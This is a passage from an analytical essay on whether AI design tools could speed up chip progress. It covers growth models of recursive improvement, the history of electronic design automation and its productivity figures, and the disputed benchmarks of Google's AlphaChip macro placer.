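None of these estimates covers price-performance. They also leave out improvements in how engineers use the transistors, which is where AI design tools mostly help. β could be different for those improvements. Some of them seem limited. A designer who has moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones has few such steps left, which would make the next gains harder to find.

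### The odds of acceleration

The research group Forethought is fairly optimistic in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It estimates from historical data that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing operations per second per dollar. This is the ratio λ/β again (1/0.2 = 5). By Forethought's test, growth accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, because the next doubling can then draw on more than twice the resources.

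A return of five is well above one, but Forethought gives only about 65% odds that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself, and about 75% that it would do so together with the software loop. It expects the return to fall as chips approach physical limits. The return is also lower if only the cognitive inputs double while laboratories and equipment stay the same. In the equation, doubling AI labour alone gives 5s doublings of output, which is 2.5 if s is 0.5 but only 0.5 if s is 0.1. Forethought's odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and it calls its numbers very rough.

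These odds are for a much larger change than the use of AI to lay out and check circuits. In Forethought's central example, AI takes over all the cognitive work in research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the lithography machines that foundries use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cognitive work makes up 60% of the input to hardware research and that half of that work is chip design. AI that did all chip design would then supply 30% of the input, above the 20% threshold, while AI that did half of it would supply 15% and fall short. A design tool could therefore be very useful to its owner without making growth accelerate.

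A loop above the threshold could also reach the limits of the current chip paradigm before growth accelerated dramatically. Forethought thinks the paradigm allows roughly a 100-fold improvement. With s = 0.5, chips would take about eight years to improve that much, and by then they would be improving about four times as fast as at the start.

### Why an elasticity below 1 need not rule acceleration out

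*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Forethought, because it puts the relevant elasticity "well below 1" in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This elasticity is the percentage change in dA/dt, the absolute amount of technological improvement per year, when the level of technology A rises by 1% and other inputs stay the same.

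They distinguish three regimes by the total elasticity, which includes every route by which better technology affects later improvement:

- Below 1, the growth rate falls as technology improves, and progress fizzles out unless people add more inputs.
- At exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- Above 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, even if no outside input grows. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

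Their statement about semiconductors applies to research with a fixed amount of labour. In the growth equation, that elasticity is 1 − β, or 0.8 with Bloom and colleagues' estimate, so growth slows, as in the first row of the first table. Forethought asks what happens when better chips also increase the labour, which adds another route from better chips to faster chip research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each route to find its strength, then add the strengths together.

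Suppose 1% better chips provide 1% more AI labour, and 1% more AI labour provides 0.5% more research effort (an AI share of 0.5). When λ is 1, the new route then adds 0.5, which brings the total to 1.3, and growth accelerates. If the AI share is 0.1 instead, the total is 0.9 and growth slows. The same semiconductor data therefore support both papers, depending on the AI share.

The first link may also not be one for one. If chip designers responded to cheaper computing by cutting their computing budgets, 1% better chips might provide only 0.5% more AI labour. Even with s = 0.5, the total would then be 1.05, barely enough for acceleration. If the extra computing power also helped train better models, 1% better chips could provide more than 1% more AI labour.

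Cunningham and colleagues attempt a calibration, but for the algorithms behind AI models rather than chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each one-point rise in the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, although it has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both numbers are very uncertain.

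Neither number applies to chips. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, with one doubling for each doubling of effort. Chips have improved by about five doublings for each doubling of effort, so a smaller speedup in research would be enough to accelerate growth. But a better AI model may speed up work on algorithms much more than work on lithography, because researchers can test algorithms on a computer.

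Growth can also accelerate without crossing any of these thresholds if spending rises quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI labour in chip research grew at that pace, with a share of only 0.1, and the other inputs kept growing at 7%, research effort would grow much faster than it ever has under Moore's law. The growth rate of chip quality would then rise by about 11% in a year, from 35% to 39%. But most of this AI labour would come from companies buying more chips, so the acceleration would stop once purchases levelled off.

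### Thinking faster than anyone can experiment

The condition sλ > β assumes that AI's share of research input stays the same however plentiful AI labour becomes. This assumption is convenient but possibly the least realistic, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for test wafers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition without assuming constant shares. Their model concerns AI research, which combines cognitive labour with computing power for experiments, and the condition depends on how easily one can replace the other. In the middle case, shares stay constant and the condition is the one above. If labour can easily replace experiments, for instance because careful researchers need fewer of them, the share drops out and λ only has to exceed β. If the two are complements, so that each is of little use without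 more of the other, research effort has an upper limit however much AI labour there is. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, and even a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough.

This could happen with chips. Suppose a research project consists of thinking followed by physical experiments, each taking half of the time, and better chips speed up only the thinking, in proportion to their quality. Thinking's initial share of 0.5 is well above the threshold of 0.2. After two doublings in chip quality, thinking takes a quarter as long, the whole project takes 62.5% of its original time, and thinking's share has fallen to exactly 0.2. From then on, the loop is too weak to accelerate. Even if thinking became instantaneous, research would never be more than twice as fast as at the start.

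Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case fits AI research by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their budgets between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. If companies shift strongly towards whichever gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. One version of their model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that one can easily replace the other. Another version, which accounted for experiments getting bigger as models do, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that staff and computing power can hardly replace each other.

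Their study has only 27 yearly observations and a lot of guesswork in the data, so it can't settle the question even for AI laboratories. I expect the answer for chips to vary by task. Simulation already replaces most physical experiments in circuit design, but process engineers still have to test a new way of etching on real silicon to learn whether it works.

### When small gains multiply

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts from a different question. Suppose that AI research capability gets a small unexpected boost. Do its effects grow with each development cycle or die away? His answer is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

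R = χa/σ

The gain a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain left after testing, integration and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The boost grows if the reproduction number, χa/σ, is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If capability is the logarithm of A, then χa corresponds to sλ and σ to β, so the threshold is the same as before. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, an AI share s of 0.5 gives a reproduction number of 2.5, and a share of 0.1 gives 0.5.

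The new part is χ. An AI tool that proposes excellent circuits contributes nothing to the next generation of chips if engineers can't verify them in time for tape-out. A company could therefore strengthen the loop by improving verification, even if the AI doesn't improve.

Burtsev finds that progress can be fast without amplifying itself. More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number R, because they speed up both the feedback and the rise in difficulty. Feedback can still speed up progress substantially when R stays below 1. In one of his simulations, AI takes 96 years to reach a high level of capability without feedback and 74 years with feedback that never brings R to 1. He chose the parameters for illustration, so only the comparison is informative.

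A loop can also amplify itself for years before anyone notices. In Burtsev's model, a small boost ξ to capability changes according to

dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ)

where v is the current speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement returns as better research. For chips that double every two years, v is about 0.35. Take σ = 0.2, χa = 0.5 and a delay of three years, which is roughly the time from the start of one chip project to deployment. A 1% lead in chip quality then grows by only about 7% a year, and takes ten years to become a 2% lead. Cutting the delay to 18 months raises this to about 8% a year, and with no delay at all it would be about 10%. At the present speed of progress, then, shorter cycles would strengthen the amplification only a little.

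Cycle length matters much more when progress is fast. However much research a company does, the boost can't grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. With R = 2.5 and a three-year delay, the limit is about 31% a year, and halving the delay doubles it. Better design tools could therefore raise the maximum speed of a loop that already amplifies (R > 1), but a shorter delay cannot push R above 1 on its own.

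The amplification may be temporary. Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm has a limit, and that progress gets harder without bound as research nears it. The reproduction number then falls below 1 again, though the lead gained while it was above 1 remains. A new kind of chip could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

### Chips and software in one loop

Burtsev's threshold applies to any technology that helps improve itself while getting harder to improve, including chips, but his numbers do not fit chips. He assumes a delay of half a year, which may be plausible for AI models but is shorter than the time between tape-out and production. He also treats physical infrastructure as a limit on which AI systems people can run, rather than as a technology that AI improves.

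Chips also spread more slowly than software, because a better chip helps only after someone makes, buys and installs it, while a more efficient algorithm can run on every existing machine almost at once. If a company keeps its machines for four years and replaces them evenly, its average chip is two years old. For work that runs on all its machines, this adds about two years to the delay.

The two technologies also improve each other, which a model of chips alone leaves out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one raises research productivity in others. Higher output also pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes faster than exponential if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.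 In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

The growth equation illustrates why small shares can matter in a network. Suppose that the amount of AI labour depends on chip quality multiplied by software efficiency, and that AI labour contributes to research on both. Each sector has its own reproduction number, sλ/β, and the combined system accelerates if the two add up to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues' figures for algorithms, 9% against a threshold of 15%, give about 0.6. An AI share of 0.1 in chip research gives 0.5. Neither sector would accelerate alone, but the combined system would, because the sum is 1.1.

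That sum is uncertain, because the chip share is hypothetical and Cunningham and colleagues are very unsure of the 9%. If AI labour supplied 5% of the input to chip research instead of 10%, the total would be 0.85 and growth would not accelerate by itself. Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. For chips, this would require AI and robots to take over the laboratory and factory work too, at least where that work and the thinking are complements.

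## What earlier design automation did to the pace of chip progress

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for about half a century, with people doing most of the thinking. IBM's engineers relied on simulation to check the logic of the 3081, a mainframe of the early 1980s, and Intel's engineers then used a 3081 to lay out the circuits of their 386 processor.

This makes electronic design automation the closest precedent for AI design tools. It may have made chips improve faster, kept them improving at the same rate as they became harder to design, or mainly made design cheaper and opened it to more people.

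### What each tool replaced

*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) gives a first-hand account of the early methods. In the 1970s, Intel's engineers designed circuits in pencil, one transistor at a time, and draftsmen turned the drawings into mask shapes, which computers stored and checked. Circuit simulators derived from SPICE, a University of California, Berkeley program, calculated how voltages changed over time, but only for circuits of up to a few hundred transistors. As late as the 286 processor, engineers found most of the slow paths only after the chip came back from the factory.

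In 1978, Intel engineers wrote one of the company's first register-transfer level (RTL) models, a FORTRAN program that imitated the logic of the 8087 coprocessor. They worked backwards from the chip's schematics and used the model to debug the microcode, the low-level programs stored on the chip. For the 286, they wrote the RTL first and translated it into transistors by hand. This worked because they let signals change only in step with a clock, so one group could get the logic right while another made sure that signals arrived in time.

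Gelsinger and colleagues trace this approach to *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, a 1980 textbook by Carver Mead and Lynn Conway. Mead and Conway reduced the details of a manufacturing process to simple design rules, and a service called MOSIS gave outsiders access to factories. PCIM's *The evolution of electronic design automation technology* credits the book with considerably increasing the complexity of chips that people could design, but gives no figures.

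Developers wrote the first placement and routing programs in the mid-1970s. According to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*, such tools became essential in the 1980s because chips had too many elements to place by hand. For the 386, Intel used a Berkeley program called TimberWolf, which rearranges cells at random and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Other Berkeley software performed logic synthesis. Engineers still designed a few large blocks by hand, including the path that carries data through the processor. For the 486, released in 1989, the team set out to automate the whole translation from RTL to layout. About 100 people designed it, and Gelsinger and colleagues think the old methods would have required a much larger team.

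*EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) describes the verification tools IBM developed for itself. Simulation found 84% of the 3081's logic errors before IBM built the hardware, and by 2000 the company's standard was above 96%. From 1982, its SAS program proved mathematically that the gates matched the RTL, so engineers no longer had to recheck the logic at the gate level. IBM also built special machines for simulation. One ran models of multiprocessor systems at 250 to 1,000 clock cycles per second, compared with 0.5 for software on a mainframe.

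*Design* (2001), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), has the best estimates of how much later steps in design automation raised designers' output. In the roadmap, the industry's engineers forecast what they would need over the next 15 years. The estimates come from the research firm Gartner/Dataquest, which measured how many logic gates one designer completed in a year in 1990 and estimated how much each new method added.

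| Method | Year | Gates per designer per year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL code (baseline) | 1990 | 4,000 | – |
| Placement and routing in-house | 1993 | 5,550 | 39% |
| Engineers who work across all design levels | 1995 | 9,090 | 64% |
| Reuse of small blocks (under 75,000 gates) | 1997 | 40,000 | 340% |
| Reuse of large blocks (up to 1 million gates) | 1999 | 56,000 | 39% |
| Integrated tools from RTL to finished layout | 2001 | 91,000 | 64% |

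Design productivity rose 23-fold in 11 years, or about 33% a year. Reusing existing designs accounts for a factor of 6.2, and everything else for a factor of 3.7, which alone would have been about 13% a year. The productivity levels are very uncertain, since a Japanese industry group put productivity in 1999 at six times Gartner's figure, even for newly designed logic.

### The design productivity gap

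Engineers who worried about design in the 1990s often quoted two annual growth rates, 58% for the number of transistors on leading-edge chips and 21% for the historical improvement in the productivity of processor designers. Both are in the 1997 edition of SIA's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, the American predecessor of the international roadmap. Together they imply that the number of designers per chip has to grow by about 30% a year (1.58 divided by 1.21).

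The SIA's design group warned that teams of more than 250 to 300 people were becoming inefficient and that a crisis was approaching. A team of 250 growing 30% a year would have reached about 3,400 people in ten years.

The warning is slightly older than the roadmap. In *Engines of Progress*, Spencer and Seitz (1997) reproduce a March 1996 chart of the "design productivity crisis", with rates of roughly 60% and 20%. The gap is also sensitive to small changes in these estimates. In *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, the verification specialist Harry Foster assumed that design productivity grew by 41% a year, which would require only 12% more designers each year.

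Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, says the industry never felt the effects of the gap. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* attributes this mainly to steady improvement in design automation and a market in ready-made blocks. In surveys of chip projects, the average peak number of design engineers rose 32% from 2007 to 2020, or about 2% a year. That is far below 30% a year, although the averages cover ordinary chips as well as the most advanced ones, whose teams may have grown faster.

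Wong and colleagues still described a gap of 25% a year in 2026. If a gap of that size had lasted since 1997, design teams would have grown more than 600-fold. The productivity figure probably leaves out much of the contribution of reuse, since Wong and colleagues estimate that companies write only 20–30% of their RTL as custom logic.

Some of the work shifted to verification. In the same surveys, the average peak number of verification engineers rose 143%, about 7% a year. The SIA's design group estimated in 1997 that verification took between a third and a half of design time, and in Siemens' 2026 survey it took roughly half of project time. Simulation became thousands of times faster over this period, but chips also became more complicated, and engineers used the extra speed to check them.

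### What design would have cost without the tools

The ITRS design group estimated in 2001 that a handheld organiser chip with 3 million logic gates cost about $15 million to design, and that it would have cost $342 million without the advances made since 1993.

This comparison restates the productivity table in dollars, so any doubts about the productivity estimates apply equally to the cost estimates. At 4,000 gates per designer per year, the chip takes 750 designer-years, and at 91,000 it takes 33. The group's assumptions about pay and software imply that a designer cost about $460,000 a year in 2001, which puts the design cost at $345 million at the lower rate and $15 million at the higher one.

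Later versions of the estimate showed a larger effect. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* reports an estimate that designing a chip in 2011 cost about $40 million and would have cost $7.7 billion without the tool advances of 1993 to 2009. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints from that year's main design automation conference that the roadmap's cost chart used data from only one company and one design.

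Nobody would have paid $342 million to design an organiser chip. The ITRS group expected that, without better tools, companies would have to put less valuable content on their chips. The tools therefore changed which chips companies could afford to design, and the $327 million difference is not money saved on a chip that somebody would have made anyway.

The ITRS group's roadmap targets also put almost all of the extra productivity into bigger designs. For a team of ten, the group wanted the number of logic transistors per designer per year to rise from 1.2 million in 2001 to 117 million in 2016, a factor of 98. Over the same 15 years, it wanted the design cycle to fall from 12 months to 9. The 1997 roadmap had a more ambitious target for design cycles, which were to become 55% shorter by 2012.

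### Whether progress sped up as the tools spread

Intel's early processors allow a rough test, because the company introduced logic synthesis with the 386. The dates and transistor counts below come from Gelsinger and colleagues.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Gain on previous | Years since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | – | – |
| 8080 | 1974 | 6,000 | 2.6x | 3 |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 4.8x | 4 |
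| 286 | 1982 | 134,000 | 4.6x | 4 |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 2.1x | 3 |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | 4.4x | 4 |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 2.6x | 4 |

The number of transistors doubled every 2.0 years (41% a year) from the 4004 to the 386, and every 2.3 years (35% a year) from the 386 to the Pentium. This shows no acceleration, though seven chips are too few to prove a slowdown. New processors arrived every three or four years both before and after synthesis, and the gain per generation did not rise.

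The people who introduced the tools wanted to maintain the pace of progress and did not expect to speed it up. Albert Yu, who managed Intel's microprocessor division, wanted to develop a new processor every two years and thought only new tools and methods would let the company keep to that schedule. Gelsinger and colleagues write that Intel could not have kept up with the growth in transistors by hiring exponentially more engineers. They also note that Gordon Moore worried in 1965 that design might not keep pace with the growth he was predicting.

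Transistor counts are an incomplete measure of progress, and the evidence on speed is less clear. Dean's figures for general-purpose processors begin in 1985 and show performance doubling every 1.5 years until 2003. Because they start almost exactly when synthesis was spreading, there is no earlier rate to compare them with. Simpler instruction sets (RISC) were also spreading in the 1980s, so even a clear jump in performance around 1985 would be hard to attribute to design tools.

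Growth in transistor density rose from 26% a year to 41% in the 1990s, because new process nodes began arriving every two years instead of about every three, and each still roughly doubled the number of transistors per area. The SIA observed in 1997 that leading companies were moving to a two-year cycle, and ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) confirmed that nodes had come every two years rather than every three as the 1994 roadmap had forecast.

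This change was in manufacturing rather than design, and the SIA attributed it to the explosive growth of the chip market. In the same document, its design group complained that design and test had made little substantial progress since 1994. EDA may have helped indirectly, because factories need a steady supply of designs to pay for themselves, and the ITRS group said that "fill the fab" had been the rallying cry for design tools.

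Automatic layout could reduce transistor density. In a roadmap table that Spencer and Seitz reproduce, microprocessor logic in 1995 had 4 million transistors per square centimetre, while automatically laid-out logic in low-volume chips had 2 million. The two kinds of chip differ in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Companies accepted the lower density because a small team could finish such a chip.

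### Why a straight trend doesn't show that the tools did nothing

Suppose a team of fixed size doubles the number of transistors with every chip, and its tools never improve. If the first chip takes two years, the second takes four and the third takes eight. If better tools instead double the team's productivity each time, every chip takes two years. A chart of the team's progress would then show steady exponential growth with no bend, because the tools keep improving.

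The gains from design automation also arrived in small steps over decades, so they should not have caused a sudden change in the pace of chip progress. Both roadmaps point out that engineers can adopt a better router or simulator as soon as somebody writes it. Manufacturing, by contrast, moves in generations, because every part of a new process has to be ready before a factory can use it.

This evidence best fits the second of the three explanations, that EDA kept the old rate of progress going. If EDA had raised the growth rate, Intel's processors should have arrived sooner or improved more with each generation. Instead, productivity rose enormously, chips became far more complex, and schedules changed much less. Design probably became somewhat faster too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reports from a 2020 survey that design times had shortened even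 as designs grew, though Siemens adds that two-thirds of projects in that survey missed their planned schedules.

The estimates of falling research productivity in semiconductors already include whatever help EDA gave. Researchers had these tools, and each doubling still took more researchers. An AI tool that raises designers' productivity by 30% a year would therefore only continue the trend of the 1990s. To make chips improve faster, AI has to raise productivity faster than that, or help with work that EDA did not reach.

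### Who can design a chip

EDA also changed the structure of the industry. Gelsinger and colleagues write that the synthesis methods Intel and Berkeley developed made the foundry business possible, because a company could now design a chip without owning a factory. *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026) makes a similar point about Mead and Conway, whose design rules and access to fabrication let outsiders share and reuse chip designs. Google and Meta now design their own AI chips without owning factories.

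The American defence research agency DARPA tried to extend design automation in 2018 with a programme called IDEA, which funded the open-source project OpenROAD. OpenROAD (2018) aimed to produce a finished layout in 24 hours, with no human involvement and no loss in power, performance or area. *The OpenROAD Project* describes the aim a little more cautiously, with equal quality coming "eventually". For comparison, a University of Michigan team needed more than ten weeks to lay out its embedded vision chips.

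The team met the time target by building a tool that can produce a manufacturable layout within 24 hours, according to UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success*. DARPA funded the work with $17.2 million over five and a half years, and designers have used the tool to tape out chips on processes from 180 down to 12 nanometres. UC San Diego's account does not compare the power, performance or area of the tool's layouts with those from commercial tools. Kahng (2022), who led the project, and Liberty (2024), in *OpenROAD Update*, both described its focus as ease of use and running time. The 12-nanometre process was well behind the leading edge by the time DARPA's funding ended in 2023.

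Even a perfect one-day layout tool would only modestly shorten the schedule of a chip like Michigan's. The ten weeks saved would be 6% to 11% of the 21 to 36 months that a typical advanced chip takes from start to production. If performance doubles every two years, finishing ten weeks earlier amounts to a one-time performance gain of about 7%. The saving would be larger for chips whose layout takes many months, if the tool could handle them.

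OpenROAD mattered more for access. A commercial tool can cost up to $1 million a year per copy, while OpenROAD is free. Tens of thousands of students have learned chip design with it, and the prototyping company Efabless credited it with more than 1,000 new designs and 500 tape-outs. These are mostly small chips that would not appear in records of leading-edge performance. Wider access could still affect long-run growth if it brings more people and companies into chip research, but that effect would be slow and hard to separate from whatever else draws people into the industry.

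### Intel's engineers with computers from 1998 or 2018

EDA has advanced through better software and methods as well as faster computers. A thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) separates the two. A commenter, Tim Tyler, had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. In response, Yudkowsky asked how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers had only 1998-era computers. He then imagined giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed without learning how to achieve it.

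He guessed that little would change in either case. Each doubling under Moore's law might take 17 or 19 months instead of 18, because computing power was not what limited Intel's research. He added that he didn't work at Intel and was ready to be corrected.

His guess implies an extremely weak loop. At one doubling every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as fast in ten years. If that speedup shortens the next doubling from 18 months to 17, then 1% more computing power speeds up progress by about 0.012%, an elasticity of about 0.012. In the growth equation, a chip loop needs an elasticity of about 0.2 to accelerate growth by itself. With that value, the sealed boxes would have cut the doubling time from 18 months to about 7.

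One commenter objected that the 1998 half of the experiment was wrong. He said engineers have to simulate a design to find its logic errors before they manufacture it, and 1998 hardware could not simulate a modern research chip. He added that the latest manufacturing processes also depended on simulation. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together and that the extra cost would still be an insignificant part of its spending. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. According to another comment, the bottleneck was manufacturing, specifically getting 45- and 32-nanometre circuits to work reliably.

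IBM's experience supports Yudkowsky on the chips of 2008. Darringer and colleagues report that a single IBM workstation, from 2000 or earlier, could simulate eight Power3 processors, a total of 128 million transistors, at 10 clock cycles per second. With hundreds or thousands of workstations, IBM could run a billion cycles over a weekend. Engineers with old computers could evidently have simulated the hundred-million-transistor chip Yudkowsky had in mind.

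The objection is much stronger for today's AI chips. AMD's MI455X has 2,500 times as many transistors as IBM's model. If simulation slows in proportion, the same workstation would take about four minutes to simulate one clock cycle and nearly 8,000 years to simulate a billion, even if the design fitted into its memory. This overstates the difficulty, because engineers check blocks separately and an AI processor repeats many of them. But a company with only such computers would probably have to design a much simpler chip.

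Yudkowsky was probably wrong to expect old and new computers to have similarly small effects. Taking computers away from engineers who depend on them can stop a project, while adding more helps only until something else holds the project up, such as writing the tests or waiting for the factory. So the engineers' dependence on their computers doesn't show that faster ones would speed them up much. Acceleration depends on the gain from faster computers, which in 2008 could not take over much of the engineers' own work.

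## Controlled comparisons of AI design tools

AI tools, unlike the faster computers of 2008, can do some of the engineers' own work. The fairest way to measure how much they help is to give a tool and a baseline the same design task. The baseline may be a human expert, an older program or a commercial product, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A tool can finish the same circuit sooner, which shortens development time, or produce a better circuit, which raises the gain per generation.

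### How AlphaChip places blocks

The most disputed comparison concerns AlphaChip, a Google program that places a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. No known method can guarantee the best arrangement of hundreds of macros in a practical amount of time.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues describe a practice round in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised 2025):

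1. Software divides the chip area into a grid and groups the small standard cells into clusters.
2. The agent puts the macros on the grid one at a time.
3. A conventional program arranges the clusters around them.
4. Another program calculates a "proxy cost" from the estimated wire length, how densely the parts are packed, and how congested the wiring is.
5. The agent receives the negative of that cost as its reward.

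The proxy cost stands in for the power, performance and area of the finished layout, which engineers learn only after the EDA tools have placed and routed everything. The agent receives its reward only after placing the last macro, so it gets little guidance on which of its hundred or more placements were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat macro placement this way but criticises it for needing a great many practice layouts (low sample efficiency).

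Google's remedy is to pre-train the agent on other blocks. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor core, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to produce a layout nearly as good as the one a pre-trained agent produced in 6.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce floorplans at least as good as those of human experts on all key measures. They also reported better results than RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, the method behind the TimberWolf program that Intel used for the 386. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the hours AlphaChip takes with the weeks or months of effort humans need.

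### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first objection to AlphaChip came from inside Google, in a 2022 manuscript known as "Stronger Baselines", which claimed that properly tuned annealing performed better. According to Goldie and colleagues, a Google committee decided that the experiments did not support this conclusion and declined to publish the manuscript. A 2023 outside test by Cheng and colleagues also favoured annealing and human experts.

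Igor Markov, a co-author of the 2022 manuscript, drew on both studies in a critique that *Communications of the ACM* published in 2024. He accused Goldie and colleagues, who wrote the *Nature* paper, of cherry-picking, misreporting and probably letting test data leak into training. They deny all of this and point out that Markov offered no new data, did not disclose that he had co-written one of the studies, and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated and put the paper through a second peer review. In September 2024 it published an addendum that clarified the methods, and it removed its warning note from the paper.

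The other participants have interests too. Kahng is senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs that AlphaChip was claimed to beat, and Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive Intelligence.

The technical objections to the 2023 test were more substantial than the accusations on either side. Goldie and colleagues complained that it skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early, and relied on old process nodes. Cheng and colleagues changed nearly all of these conditions and reran the test, and an IEEE journal accepted the updated paper in December 2025 after two rounds of review.

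| | Google's set-up | 2023 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | 200 (suggested in the public code) | 200 | 400 |
| Process node | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The comparison covered three open-source designs on three processes each, for nine cases. AlphaChip beat simulated annealing on total timing violations in six of them. Annealing produced shorter wires in seven cases and a lower proxy cost in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

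BlackParrot, a four-core processor, was one of AlphaChip's worst cases. These are the results on the 45-nanometre process:

| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Wire length | Power | Slowest path misses its target by | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4,569 mW | 230 ps | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4,512 mW | 230 ps | 11 hours |
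| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4,429 mW | 144 ps | 20 minutes |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4,470 mW | 97 ps | Under 12 hours |

The target clock cycle was 1,300 picoseconds. The human layout could achieve 1,397 picoseconds and AlphaChip's 1,530, so the human layout could run about 10% faster. On the much smaller Ariane design, at the same process node, the two tied on this measure.

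The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing, so AlphaChip was optimizing the wrong target here. Cheng and colleagues separately checked 30 Ariane layouts and found that the proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with wire length but less than 0.1 with either measure of timing. (A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.) Goldie and colleagues had responded to a similar finding in 2023 by saying that machine learning often succeeds with weakly correlated targets. That is true, but it is a weak defense of AlphaChip when competing methods do better on the final measures.

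### What is settled about AlphaChip

AlphaChip produces layouts good enough for real chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 in Google's TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in its successor, Trillium, and 7 in the general-purpose Axion processor. They say the TPU team took a long time to trust the tool, which makes sense because a poor layout would hurt a multi-billion-dollar project. These numbers show that Google finds AlphaChip useful, but they do not measure how much it improved the chips.

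On public designs, the version of AlphaChip Google released does not consistently beat good conventional methods, and it uses far more computing power. For BlackParrot, Cheng and colleagues report that it used about 21,500 CPU-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial placer. Their hardware ran AlphaChip about 2.6 times slower than Google's recommended set-up, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

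More computing power probably wouldn't reverse the result. Both sides cite a 2022 Google study in which extra GPUs improved the layouts, but that study used at most eight, the same number that Cheng and colleagues used. The effect of pre-training is less clear. It made little difference to training time on Ariane. On an enlarged version with 532 macros, AlphaChip succeeded only with pre-training, although annealing still needed 12% less wire and took 10 hours, compared with AlphaChip's 189. When Cheng and colleagues tried to pre-train their own model on larger or more varied sets of blocks, training often failed, and they do not know whether more computing power would fix this.

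Nobody outside Google can check how well AlphaChip does on Google's own blocks. In May 2020, Google ran a blind test on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1 with 4 ties. It also had the best layout more often than human experts did. The test was well designed, but the blocks are secret, commercial tool licences forbid Google from publishing comparisons with named products, and commercial tools have had six years to improve.

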